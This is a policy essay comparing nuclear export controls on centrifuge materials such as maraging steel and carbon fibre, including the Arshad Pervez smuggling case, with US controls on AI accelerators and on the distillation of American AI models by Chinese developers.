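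Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. CNAS considers distillation a serious threat but says its effect is very hard to measure. Testing it properly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

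### The American measures of 2026

The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 told government departments to share intelligence with AI companies, help them improve their defences and look for ways to hold foreign offenders accountable. It was a policy statement without sanctions, as The Next Web noted. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require official assessments of such campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

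Government Executive (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum in June directed senior officials, including the defence secretary, to work with companies to prevent others from stealing, copying or compromising advanced models. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Zhou (2026) observed in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation.

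In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on the large-scale distillation of American models. It named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, and share what they learn. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

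Most of this work falls to the companies that sell access to the models. Customs officers have nothing to inspect, and an improper request can look like a legitimate one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Michigan Public (2026) that finding unauthorised distillation would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

The companies' defences seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. The remote-access rule, which took effect that month, could delay the model into 2027. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to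 a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. These accounts come from a few people and cover only two companies, and Z.AI did release a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones. Still, they suggest that Chinese developers depend on both answers from American models and American chips, and that losing either would slow them down.

Washington would have little reason to act against distillation if chip controls alone could keep Chinese models far behind. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that policy should treat distillation and access to advanced chips together. That seems right, since a developer short of chips has more reason to distil, and blocking distillation would force it to do more of the work on its own chips.

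Defences against distillation have the same limits that the AEC saw in classification. They cannot protect answers that a rival has already collected, and they work only if everyone with a comparable model cooperates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint mechanism against distillation, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). But once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from that developer's model instead, and they can do so without permission if its weights are public.

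## Substitutes: aluminium, maraging steel and carbon fibre, and their counterparts in chips

Distillation reduces the computing a Chinese developer needs, so it is a partial substitute for chips. The second of the six conditions for a controlled input to be a chokepoint is that no substitute is good enough for the buyer. Centrifuge rotors are a useful first test of this condition because engineers have made them from aluminium, maraging steel and carbon fibre.

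### Zippe's first machines and the switch to steel

Zippe's early centrifuge did not need maraging steel, though the alloy comes up often in accounts of nuclear smuggling. Wellerstein writes that the machine involved no special materials, and summarises Kemp's finding that most of the engineering ideas behind it dated from around 1900. In Kemp's view, the Manhattan Project, which predated maraging steel, could have built a working centrifuge with the technology of the day if its engineers had developed their design further.

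Zippe and his associates switched from aluminium to maraging steel in the 1960s, after he had returned to West Germany, according to *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a 2004 *New York Times* article that includes an interview with him and was reposted by The Electricity Forum. The stronger rotors could spin faster without breaking, so they enriched uranium more quickly.

Zippe's group probably adopted maraging steel at Jülich in the middle or late 1960s, though this is an inference from the order of events. The Deutsches Museum's *NL 279 Zippe, Gernot*, a guide to Zippe's papers, records that a new company in Jülich took over Degussa's centrifuge laboratory in 1964. There Zippe improved his original centrifuge until it was ready for industrial production, in about 1967, and also worked on a more powerful successor. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International associates maraging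 steel with the more powerful machines.

Urenco's German G-1 centrifuge used aluminium, and the later G-2 used steel and performed better, according to Arab News' *New Iranian Nuke Secrets Revealed* (2004). Khan had access to Urenco's designs in the 1970s, and Western intelligence agencies later concluded that Pakistan had built both machines.

A government that refuses to export maraging steel may keep the buyer from building a better centrifuge, but the buyer may still be able to build a worse one. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could control.

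However, the worse machines each do less work, so a secret plant needs more of them for the same output. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges* points out that more powerful machines can fit into smaller sites, which are easier to conceal. Keeping a country on its first machine may therefore help outsiders find the plant, even if it doesn't stop the programme.

Using aluminium also doesn't avoid export controls entirely. The dual-use list covers strong aluminium alloys, although these have many more civilian users than maraging steel does. Some aluminium centrifuges also contain a little maraging steel, including the IR-1, which Iran developed from a design that Khan's network supplied. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, found that a shortage of maraging steel was "sharply limiting" the number of IR-1s Iran could make, the Pakistani newspaper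 Dawn reported.

This is consistent with Wellerstein's account of the early machine. Iran was copying a particular design, and anyone who copies a design needs the materials it specifies. Engineers who start from the published research can choose materials they can get. Controls on the steel are therefore likely to affect Khan's customers more than the kind of small, self-reliant team that Kemp studied.

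### Carbon fibre as a way around the steel

European centrifuge makers moved from steel to carbon fibre although nobody was denying them steel. The Deutsches Museum records that West German machine types D1 to D5 focused on steel (it doesn't specify the alloy) and that carbon fibre was introduced with the D6. Enrichment Technology, a centrifuge maker owned jointly by Urenco and the French company Areva, has used carbon fibre products since the early 1980s, according to *Enrichment Technology Company Limited*, its entry in the German industrial directory Leichtbauatlas.

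Nuclear Engineering International estimates that the output of the Urenco partners' best machines rose almost a hundredfold between the first aluminium and steel models and the carbon fibre machines of 2004. The material accounts for only part of this, because engineers also changed much else about the design. A company that sells enrichment has to care about the cost of each unit of separative work, so it will keep replacing machines that already work.

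Carbon fibre also offered Iran a way to manage with less maraging steel, which was hard to get. Iran had bought some of the steel abroad between 1985 and 1997. In 1995 it received drawings of the P-2, Pakistan's more advanced centrifuge, from Khan's network. According to the IAEA's account, which the Institute for Science and International Security (2008) summarised, Iran did not start work on the P-2 until 2002 because it was short of staff. A private workshop then made a small number of modified rotors from composite material and tested them.

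The IAEA documented those rotors, but Iran's reason for changing the material is less certain. *Technical Challenges*, an article on the French educational website La Radioactivité, attributes the change to the difficulty of producing the steel. That is plausible, but the Institute for Science and International Security noted that carbon fibre rotors were also cheaper to make and that the new machine matched the P-2's output. Iran might therefore have chosen carbon fibre even with plenty of steel.

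Iran still faced export controls after switching materials, because strong fibres have been on the dual-use list since 1992. The Iran Times reported that the Institute later concluded United Nations sanctions were restricting Iran's access to both materials. If governments control every good substitute, a buyer who gives up on one still has to find a supplier for another.

| Iranian machine | Main rotor material | Use of maraging steel |
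|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | Aluminium | Some parts |
| IR-2m | Carbon fibre | Some parts |
| IR-4 | Carbon fibre | None in the rotor assembly |
| IR-6 | Probably carbon fibre | Suspected since 2021 |

The Iran Primer estimates that the IR-2m and IR-4 each do at least four times as much work as the IR-1. Iran was testing both by 2009 but did not use either to stockpile enriched uranium before 2019. Export controls cannot explain all of that delay, because from 2015 the nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries allowed Iran to produce enriched uranium only with the IR-1. Iran kept to that limit until the year after the United States withdrew.

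Iran later seems to have become interested in maraging steel again. In *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel*, Burkhard and Albright cite IAEA reports and a 2021 video from Iran's atomic energy organisation as evidence of interest in using metal for a part of the IR-6 that Iran had earlier declared as carbon fibre. Also in 2021, an Iranian university announced a Farsi translation of a British textbook on maraging steels. The university stressed their use in the nuclear industry, which the original book's description did not treat as a main use. One of the two translators became head of a research institute at the atomic energy organisation later that year.

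Nobody has publicly confirmed that the metal is maraging steel. Burkhard and Albright infer that it is because maraging steel would be the most logical choice for a centrifuge. They also report speculation that Iran had made no new IR-2m machines for years because it lacked the steel. They do not know whether Iran has learned to make the high-grade alloy or has found a foreign supplier, but they suggest that it may have done one or both, or may be planning to.

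The metal parts are much better evidence than the textbook, which does not explain how to make the steel. A university might also translate such a book for many reasons. If the inference about the metal is right, carbon fibre was only a partial substitute. Iran already had the IR-4, which has an all-fibre rotor assembly, yet its engineers went back to metal for part of a newer machine.

### Older machines, more chips and better methods

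A country that cannot buy the best AI accelerators can make its own on older equipment, use a larger number of weaker chips, or get more out of each chip, and Chinese companies have done all three.

An EUV machine can print very fine circuit patterns in a single exposure. A foundry that has only DUV machines can approach the same fineness by splitting a pattern into parts and printing them one after another. This takes more time on expensive machines. Each exposure must also line up with the ones before it, and every extra step can introduce a defect. These problems lower the yield, which is the share of chips on a disc that work.

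Poor yield does more harm to AI accelerators than to phone chips, because accelerators are much larger and a single defect can ruin a whole chip. In a simple model where defects fall at random, the yield *Y* is

*Y* = e^(−*DA*)

where *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip. Suppose that *D* is 0.1. A phone chip of 1 square centimetre then has a yield of about 90 per cent, and an accelerator of 8 square centimetres has a yield of about 45 per cent. If the extra exposures double the number of defects, the phone chip's yield falls to 82 per cent but the accelerator's falls to 20 per cent.

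These defect rates are invented, and manufacturers can salvage some chips by switching off the faulty parts. But the example shows why success with phone chips is weak evidence of success with accelerators. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone that surprised American officials in 2023, as a product that export controls failed to prevent. Huawei also makes accelerators, but far fewer than the American-led industry does.

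In the example, the fall from 45 to 20 per cent more than doubles the manufacturing cost of each working accelerator, which a government can cover with subsidies. It also cuts the factory's output of working accelerators by more than half, which is harder to fix with money if the foundry cannot freely import more machines.

A developer who makes up for weaker chips by using more of them also needs more electricity. Suppose a foreign chip does three times as much work as a domestic one on the same amount of electricity. Replacing 10,000 foreign chips then takes 30,000 domestic ones and three times the electricity. In practice it takes even more chips, because developers split a large model across many chips, which must keep exchanging results. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, write that this communication drastically slows training. If it reduced the larger cluster's useful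 output by a fifth, the developer would need 37,500 chips.

Relying on both older lithography and larger clusters multiplies their disadvantages. If a foundry gets half as many working chips from its machines, and each chip is a third as powerful, it provides only a sixth of the computing power. Cheap electricity makes it easier to run a large cluster of weak chips, but the foundry still has to make all those chips.

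The remaining substitute is more efficient methods, which critics of chip controls emphasise most. In November 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a language model that matched or beat other leading open models of the time on several tests. Tencent trained it on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that complied with the American limits then in force. Gupta and colleagues examined the published code to see how Tencent had done it.

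Hunyuan-Large is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for any given piece of text, so the model can be larger for the same amount of computing. Tencent also stored many of the numbers in the calculation with fewer digits, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast on some chips. It used a Microsoft software library to spread the model's data across many chips. The H20 suited this approach because it has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the usual version of Nvidia's stronger H100, although it calculates more slowly.

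Such savings can come with almost no loss of quality. Gupta and colleagues cite a test on a small Meta model in which halving the number of digits changed a standard measure of its predictions by about 0.02 per cent. The savings mainly require time from engineers who know how to combine these methods.

Tencent's success does not show that hardware controls are "futile", the word used in the paper's subtitle. The H20 was an American chip, so Tencent had not replaced its American supplier. It had made good use of what the supplier could still legally sell, which bears on where to set the limit. Most of the methods were also common elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues describe American university laboratories that rely on similar techniques because they cannot afford the best chips.

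Chatham House makes a similar case about DeepSeek, which released a high-performing model at a much lower price than its American competitors. It credits better memory management and synthetic data (training material generated by other models) rather than access to the most advanced chips. It also accepts evidence that the controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies have. These findings can both be true, since DeepSeek could be very good at using its chips and still do better with more of them.

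### A fixed target or a moving one

A country that wants a few bombs needs a fixed amount of highly enriched uranium, and it hardly matters that another country's centrifuges could have produced it more cheaply. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 with uranium from machines based on designs that Khan had taken in the 1970s. European manufacturers had been using carbon fibre for well over a decade by 1998, but Pakistan was not competing with them to sell enrichment services.

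A substitute that is good enough for a weapons programme can leave a leading AI developer steadily further behind, because customers and governments compare its models with the best ones available. If its chips cost three times as much to run, it can serve fewer users or run fewer experiments for the same money, while its rivals spend what they save on improving their next model.

When two developers adopt the same more efficient method, fixed targets come closer for both, but the gap in computing power between them stays the same. Suppose an American developer has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and both learn a method that halves the computing needed for any given result. Each can now do twice as much, so the American developer keeps its tenfold advantage, but the Chinese developer can now reach some levels of ability that it could not reach before.

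The advantage would shrink if the Chinese developer found a better method and kept it secret, and it would matter less if extra computing power stopped producing much better models. Chatham House adds that countries are competing to put AI to use as well as to build the best model, and that smaller models are becoming more valuable for particular jobs. For example, a small model on a mediocre chip may be enough for a company that wants software to sort invoices. Chip controls do little to hold back such uses, except by making chips scarce or expensive.

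The quality of centrifuges can also matter to a weapons programme. A government that expects inspectors or an air strike has reason to want faster machines and a smaller plant. Iran kept developing new centrifuges long after it had one that worked. Withholding the better material can therefore matter a good deal, because it slows the programme and makes it harder to hide.

The contrast between bombs and AI is also too simple because some dangerous uses of AI, like building a bomb, require only a fixed level of capability. A terrorist who wants help making a nerve agent needs a model that knows enough chemistry, and a criminal who wants to write convincing fraudulent emails needs one that writes well enough, whether or not better models exist. Someone with a modest budget may not need to train a model, because modifying one that another developer has released can cost very little, as it did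 with Llama 2 Chat.

For these uses, chip controls have the same weakness as controls on maraging steel. They make the best version harder to obtain, but a cheaper one may be enough. With chips, the problem also grows over time, because more efficient methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Zippe's aluminium centrifuge got no easier to build unless the materials or the builder's skills improved, whereas a small AI model can gain abilities each year on the same chip.

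Other harmful uses depend on who has the better model. A hacker looking for flaws in a well-defended network is competing with the people who maintain it. If the defenders have a stronger model, they may find and repair the flaws first, making the hacker's weaker model less useful. But the weaker model may still be enough against a small hospital that has not updated its software in years. Military uses can also be competitive, since each side's systems have to work against the other's.

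Even where the target is fixed, slowing a developer down can be useful. The companies with the most computing power will usually reach a dangerous ability first, and Toner calls the time before others catch up an adaptation buffer. A hospital could use that time to update its software, for example. Inferior chips may lengthen the buffer by delaying developers that train their own models, but not if the leading company releases its model's weights at once.

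Chatham House would also control access to the models themselves, by limiting what users can ask and at what scale, and by having cloud companies verify users' identities. These controls could apply to someone who misuses a model without buying chips, unless the model is already on their own computer.

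## Telling a controlled item from ordinary trade

An export control on maraging steel or AI accelerators works only if someone notices when a suspicious buyer orders them, and that person is usually a company's sales employee who mostly handles harmless orders. The third condition is therefore that exporters and officials can tell the controlled item from ordinary trade. Arshad Pervez's attempt to buy maraging steel for Pakistan was an unusually thorough test of this condition, because experts argued in court over what the steel was for.

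### Pervez's order

Pervez moved from Pakistan to Canada in 1967 and set up an import-export company in Toronto in 1986. It had contracts for goods such as pillows, food, small televisions and lumber. That October he started looking for maraging steel and contacted Carpenter Technology, a specialty steelmaker in Pennsylvania. He told Carpenter that his customer would remelt the steel. The appeal judge Scirica recounted in *United States of America v. Arshad Z. Pervez* (1989) that a Carpenter official named Tomley did not think anyone in Pakistan could do that. Tomley reported the inquiry to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Customs Service.

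Carpenter had help recognising the order. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *United States v. Arshad Pervez, Criminal Number 87-00283, Exhibit List* (1987) lists a letter about exporting maraging steel that the Commerce Department sent the company in May 1985. Tomley also told Pervez that the department had directed Carpenter not to make the steel for Pakistan, because it believed the steel would go to a nuclear plant outside safeguards. A steelmaker without such a warning might have filled the order.

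Tomley kept negotiating on behalf of the Customs Service, and an undercover agent joined him, posing as a Carpenter marketing analyst. Pervez gave them contradictory uses for the steel: Pakistan's space agency, a research project at Karachi University, rocket motors, high-speed compressors and turbines, and anti-tank weapons. The licence application, dated 12 December 1986, was for about 25 metric tons costing about $260,000.

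The undercover agent suggested that the licensing officer might need a payment. Pervez agreed to $5,000, then asked whether $3,000 would be enough. In January 1987 he gave $1,000 to a second agent, who was posing as the officer. This agent asked whether the customer would let an inspector see the steel in use, and Pervez said he did not know.

About a month later, Pervez sent Carpenter two end-use statements saying the steel was for turbines and compressors. One came from his customer, a company in Lahore called Multinational, and the other from a Pakistani government research council. According to Scirica, Multinational had told him to invent any use that would satisfy the American authorities. The Commerce Department then issued a sham licence to keep the investigation going, and Pervez also asked for beryllium, a metal with nuclear uses. Customs agents arrested him in July 1987, when he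 came to Philadelphia for the first shipment.

### Twenty uses or one

Whether the maraging steel that Arshed Pervez wanted needed an export licence depended partly on its shape. According to a State Department telegram quoted in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), international controls specifically covered tubes, but Pervez wanted raw bars, which needed a licence only if the exporter had reason to know they would be used to enrich uranium. Raw bars can be made into many things, and they need more work than tubes to become rotors.

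In August 1987 Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, raised the case with Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia. Zia denied that Pervez had any connection with the government and said the steel could be "used for 20 or more different things". Armacost said a gas centrifuge was the only apparent use for this grade. They could both have been right if Zia meant maraging steel in general rather than this grade.

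The experts at the trial disagreed in much the same way. *Pervez Trial Status* (Schwartz, 1987), by a State Department lawyer, relays the prosecutor's account. Two witnesses from Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, testified that the steel must have been for centrifuges. The defence's expert said this grade had other uses, but the judge did not let him testify that Pakistan might want it for compressors and turbines. The jurors later made clear they believed the steel was for Pakistan's enrichment plant.

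Specialists outside the trial have also described the market for maraging steel differently. GAO (1994), the audit office of the US Congress, listed the steel among items with few non-nuclear uses and found that the government had rarely licensed its export to the countries GAO examined. By contrast, Milhollin (2002), in *Reauthorizing the Export Administration Act*, told Congress that companies in six countries made the steel and that it looked much like stainless steel. Staff at the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which Milhollin directed, had telephoned two American steel companies and a British one, and all three explained how to order 25 tons for delivery in less than a month.

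Milhollin had a reason to stress how easy maraging steel was to buy. The bill before Congress would have freed "mass market" goods from export licensing, and Milhollin wanted to show that these included dangerous goods such as maraging steel. Carbon fibre was another example, since manufacturers use it in skis, tennis rackets and golf clubs. Milhollin's point about supply does not contradict GAO's count of licences, because a product can be easy to order and still have few kinds of customer.

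The circumstances of an order can reveal its purpose even when the goods are identical to those in ordinary trade. The strongest evidence against Pervez was his changing story and the words "my expert is procurement manager for nuclear plant" in his notebooks, rather than the steel itself. Milhollin gave an example from 1998, when Iraq bought six machines for treating kidney stones. Each contained a precise electronic switch that could also trigger a nuclear weapon. Iraq asked for 120 more switches as spare parts. These fitted the machines but were more than any hospital needed.

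Exporters can notice such things only if they know what to look for. In 2002 the Customs Service was sending agents to warn American companies about roughly 100 sensitive items. Warning companies this way is practical for a specialty steel with few makers, but much harder for something that thousands of distributors sell.

### The verdict and the aid to Pakistan

On 17 December 1987 the jury convicted Pervez of conspiracy, attempting to export beryllium and three counts of making false statements about the use of the steel. It acquitted him on the three bribery counts, on which he had argued that the agents entrapped him. He faced up to 25 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), and was sentenced to five years.

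While Pervez was appealing his convictions, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that a defendant could both deny a crime and claim entrapment. The appeal court therefore ordered a new trial on the conspiracy and beryllium counts, and a hearing on whether he had further evidence of entrapment on the other three. In 1990 Pervez pleaded no contest to the beryllium count, and the authorities released him, counting the time he had already served as his sentence.

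Beryllium was on the control list, so prosecutors only had to show that the defendant had tried to export it without the required licence. For the steel, they had to prove that he had lied about its use. A control that depends on the buyer's purpose can work, but it is harder to enforce. In this case, it took months of undercover meetings, seized papers from Canada and a dispute between metallurgists.

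The Solarz amendment, a 1985 law, required the American government to cut off aid to any country that illegally tried to obtain American goods for a nuclear explosive. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to apply the law to Pakistan. The State Department did not, because Pakistan was channelling American aid to the Afghan fighters opposing the Soviet occupation, and talks with the Soviet Union over Afghanistan had reached a critical stage.

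The State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the purchasing network could not exist without Pakistani government "approval, protection, and funding". Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that the department still advised keeping the aid. On the day of the verdict, President Reagan certified in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1987) that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device, a condition of further aid. In January 1988 he invoked and waived the Solarz amendment. In its statement, published by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House argued that cutting aid would harm American strategic interests and was unlikely to restrain Pakistan's nuclear programme.

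Carpenter's report stopped the shipment and gave the US government evidence against the Pakistani government. US officials had other reasons not to act on that evidence, and better control lists would not have changed those reasons.

### Lists by purpose and lists by property

Officials can define a controlled item by its intended purpose or by its measurable properties. The trigger list mostly uses purpose. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls metal vessels "especially designed or prepared to contain the core of a nuclear reactor". A brewery's steel tank falls outside that definition, however large or strong it is, so its supplier doesn't have to consider nuclear rules.

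A purpose-based definition works well for finished equipment, which often has no other sensible use, but badly for parts and materials that many industries buy. In 1979 British diplomats asked Switzerland about a Swiss company selling valves to Pakistan. Nonpro Archive's *Page 18 from FCO 96949* (1979) summarises the Swiss reply that the country's regulations listed centrifuge assemblies but not their parts, so the government had no legal basis to stop the sales. Britain had a similar worry about inverters, which control the electricity supply to motors. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 41-42 from FCO 37/2114* (2023) describes a telegram that calls such goods "grey areas", because the suppliers knew they could be useful in nuclear plants but had left them off the trigger list.

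The dual-use list defines many of these goods by their properties. Its entry for maraging steel specifies a strength, so a laboratory can test whether a sample qualifies without knowing who ordered it or why. The entry also covers steel that can reach that strength but has not yet done so.

A property-based entry can also cover a device sold under another name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* (2014) revised the American entry for frequency changers, another name for inverters. It noted that companies also market devices with the listed performance as generators, test equipment and motor drives. It also added a control on software and digital keys that raise a device's performance to the listed level, because a seller could otherwise ship a device with limited performance and unlock the rest later.

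The drawback is that a measurement gives no information about the buyer. An aircraft manufacturer and a centrifuge programme may order steel of the same strength. A low strength threshold covers more harmless orders, while a high one may leave usable steel uncontrolled just below it. Following a 2012 decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the 2014 rule lowered the American strength threshold for maraging steel, so that somewhat weaker steel also needed a licence.

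### Measuring a chip

The chip controls mainly use measured properties, chiefly total processing performance (TPP). The October 2023 rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security defines it, in essence, as

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Many chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so counting operations alone would make such a chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits. Multiplying by the bit length removes that difference. If the products still differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

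When a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the legal text counts that step as two operations because manufacturers' data sheets normally do. It uses the chip's speed for ordinary calculations, not the higher speed that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

This matters for Nvidia's H100. The data sheet for its most powerful version advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but this assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers. The ordinary figure is half as large, about 1,979 trillion, so

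TPP of H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

For the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Either figure leads to the same result:

TPP of H20 = 296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the changes were meant to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a company cut an H100 into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960 but the same density as the whole, so regulators could still identify it as a piece of a powerful design.

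Export Compliance Daily sets out the thresholds, which create two groups of controlled chips.

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| More powerful chips | 4,800 or more | Any |
| More powerful chips | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful chips | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Less powerful chips | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100's processor has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4, so the chip is far above the thresholds on both measures. The H20 uses the same processor design with many of its cores switched off. This lowers its performance but not its area, so its density is only about 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold. Its TPP is also 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, so it needed no licence under these thresholds.

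The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says that the H100 exceeds the TPP thresholds almost tenfold. That is correct for the lowest threshold, 1,600, which applies to dense chips. But less dense chips could legally have a TPP above 1,600, and the H100 has less than seven times the TPP of one such chip, the H20.

### The A800, H800 and H20

The first chip rule, in October 2022, covered chips with a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, but only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training depends on that exchange, so a slow connection should have made a chip less useful for it.

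Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was just above the processing threshold and exactly at the connection threshold. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with a slower connection. The H800, a similarly modified H100, followed in 2023. Both kept the full processing speed for AI calculations.

| Chip | TPP | Connection, gigabytes per second | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
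|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The slower connection handicapped the chips less than officials had assumed. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with engineering to limit the time the chips spent waiting for one another. Officials had already changed the rule in October 2023, when they dropped connection speed as a criterion, as the National Law Review reported, and added performance density. These changes brought the A800 and H800 under control.

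Nvidia responded with the H20. The controls no longer limited connection speed, so the chip had the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second but far less processing power. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density. It also calculated that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would be over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference (running a trained model). The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* identifies this chip as the H20.

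A chip with less than a sixth of the H100's TPP can be faster because TPP does not measure how quickly a chip reads from memory. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory. This reading often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second, about 19 per cent more than the usual H100's 3.35, which is close to the difference in speed SemiAnalysis calculated.

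For training, where processing power matters more, the H20 is much worse than the H100. But the Institute for Progress argued that inference had become central to improving models as well as running them, and called for controls on inference chips. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. The government later allowed H20 sales again and approved sales of the much more powerful H200.

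In both rounds Nvidia followed the rule as written, and nobody had to lie about what the chips were for. When a threshold is precise, exporters know exactly what they may sell, and so do chip designers. Steelmakers can also aim just below a threshold, but a steel's strength is closely related to what makes it useful in a rotor. A chip's usefulness for AI depends on several things besides processing speed, and which matters most depends on the job.

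### Gaming cards

Gaming graphics cards are the hardest chips to classify. They do many of the same calculations as AI accelerators, but ordinary people buy them in shops. A rule based only on performance would have treated some of them like data centre equipment.

The October 2023 rule therefore also depends on purpose. It exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The wording resembles "especially designed or prepared" and has the same weakness, because the maker's marketing can show whom a card is meant for but cannot stop a buyer from installing it in a data centre.

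Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, so exporting it to China required a licence. A few months later Nvidia released a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Players would notice only a modest difference. The lost processing power might matter less to an AI developer than the card having less memory and slower connections than the H100, but the rule does not measure memory or connection speed in a gaming card.

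### A fixed property and a moving threshold

Maraging steel that was strong enough for a centrifuge rotor in 1987 is still strong enough today, so improvements in other steels do not make the old threshold obsolete. Officials may still change the threshold as they learn more about what centrifuge builders can use, as they did in 2014.

Chip performance changes much faster. The threshold of 4,800 was just below the TPP of the A100, one of the best accelerators of 2020. The H100 of 2022 had more than three times that TPP, and Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, had about 36,000, seven and a half times the threshold. The best gaming card went from just above the threshold to about 6,700 in early 2025, so a threshold that once picked out specialised data centre equipment was starting to include consumer goods.

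American officials have dealt with this before with computers, which made up 86 per cent of the dual-use nuclear licences that GAO examined in 1994. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a licence exception available for some microprocessors that could perform 6,500 million theoretical operations per second or more, a speed that an ordinary phone now far exceeds. It explained the change as a response to technological progress.

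If officials leave a chip threshold unchanged, China can still buy the same chips, but those chips fall further behind the best ones each year. The control becomes stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it. It also covers more ordinary products, which makes controlled items harder to tell from other trade. If officials raise the threshold to keep up, they ease the burden on exporters of gaming cards but also allow China to buy better accelerators, unless they can find another measurement that separates gaming cards from accelerators.

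The choice of threshold makes a large difference for AI chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that policy changes then under discussion could reduce the performance gap caused by American export controls from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. No plausible change to the strength threshold for maraging steel would affect a buyer's options that much.

Individual AI chips are easier to identify than steel bars. A few companies design them, each model has a name and a data sheet, and the manufacturer can calculate a model's total processing performance (TPP) once and use that figure for every unit it sells. Pervez's prosecutors had to establish what 25 tons of steel would be used for. Officials avoid most of that argument with chips by controlling exports to a whole country, whatever the buyer's purpose, but they have to keep deciding which chips to include.

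## How few suppliers there are and whether they act together

Recognising a controlled item does little good if the buyer can get it from another supplier. The fourth condition for a chokepoint is therefore that the suppliers are few and act together. Having few suppliers makes an agreement easier but does not guarantee one, since two companies in different countries can still undercut each other. Governments can also make a larger group, even thirty companies, refuse to sell.

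### European sales to Pakistan and Iraq

In the 1970s and 1980s, most companies able to supply a centrifuge programme were in the United States, western Europe and Japan. Steelmakers in all three produced maraging steel. Japanese, American and British companies led the carbon fibre market, and West German companies were among the best-known makers of balancing machines. The governments of these countries were on friendly terms, so they could have agreed to refuse exports.

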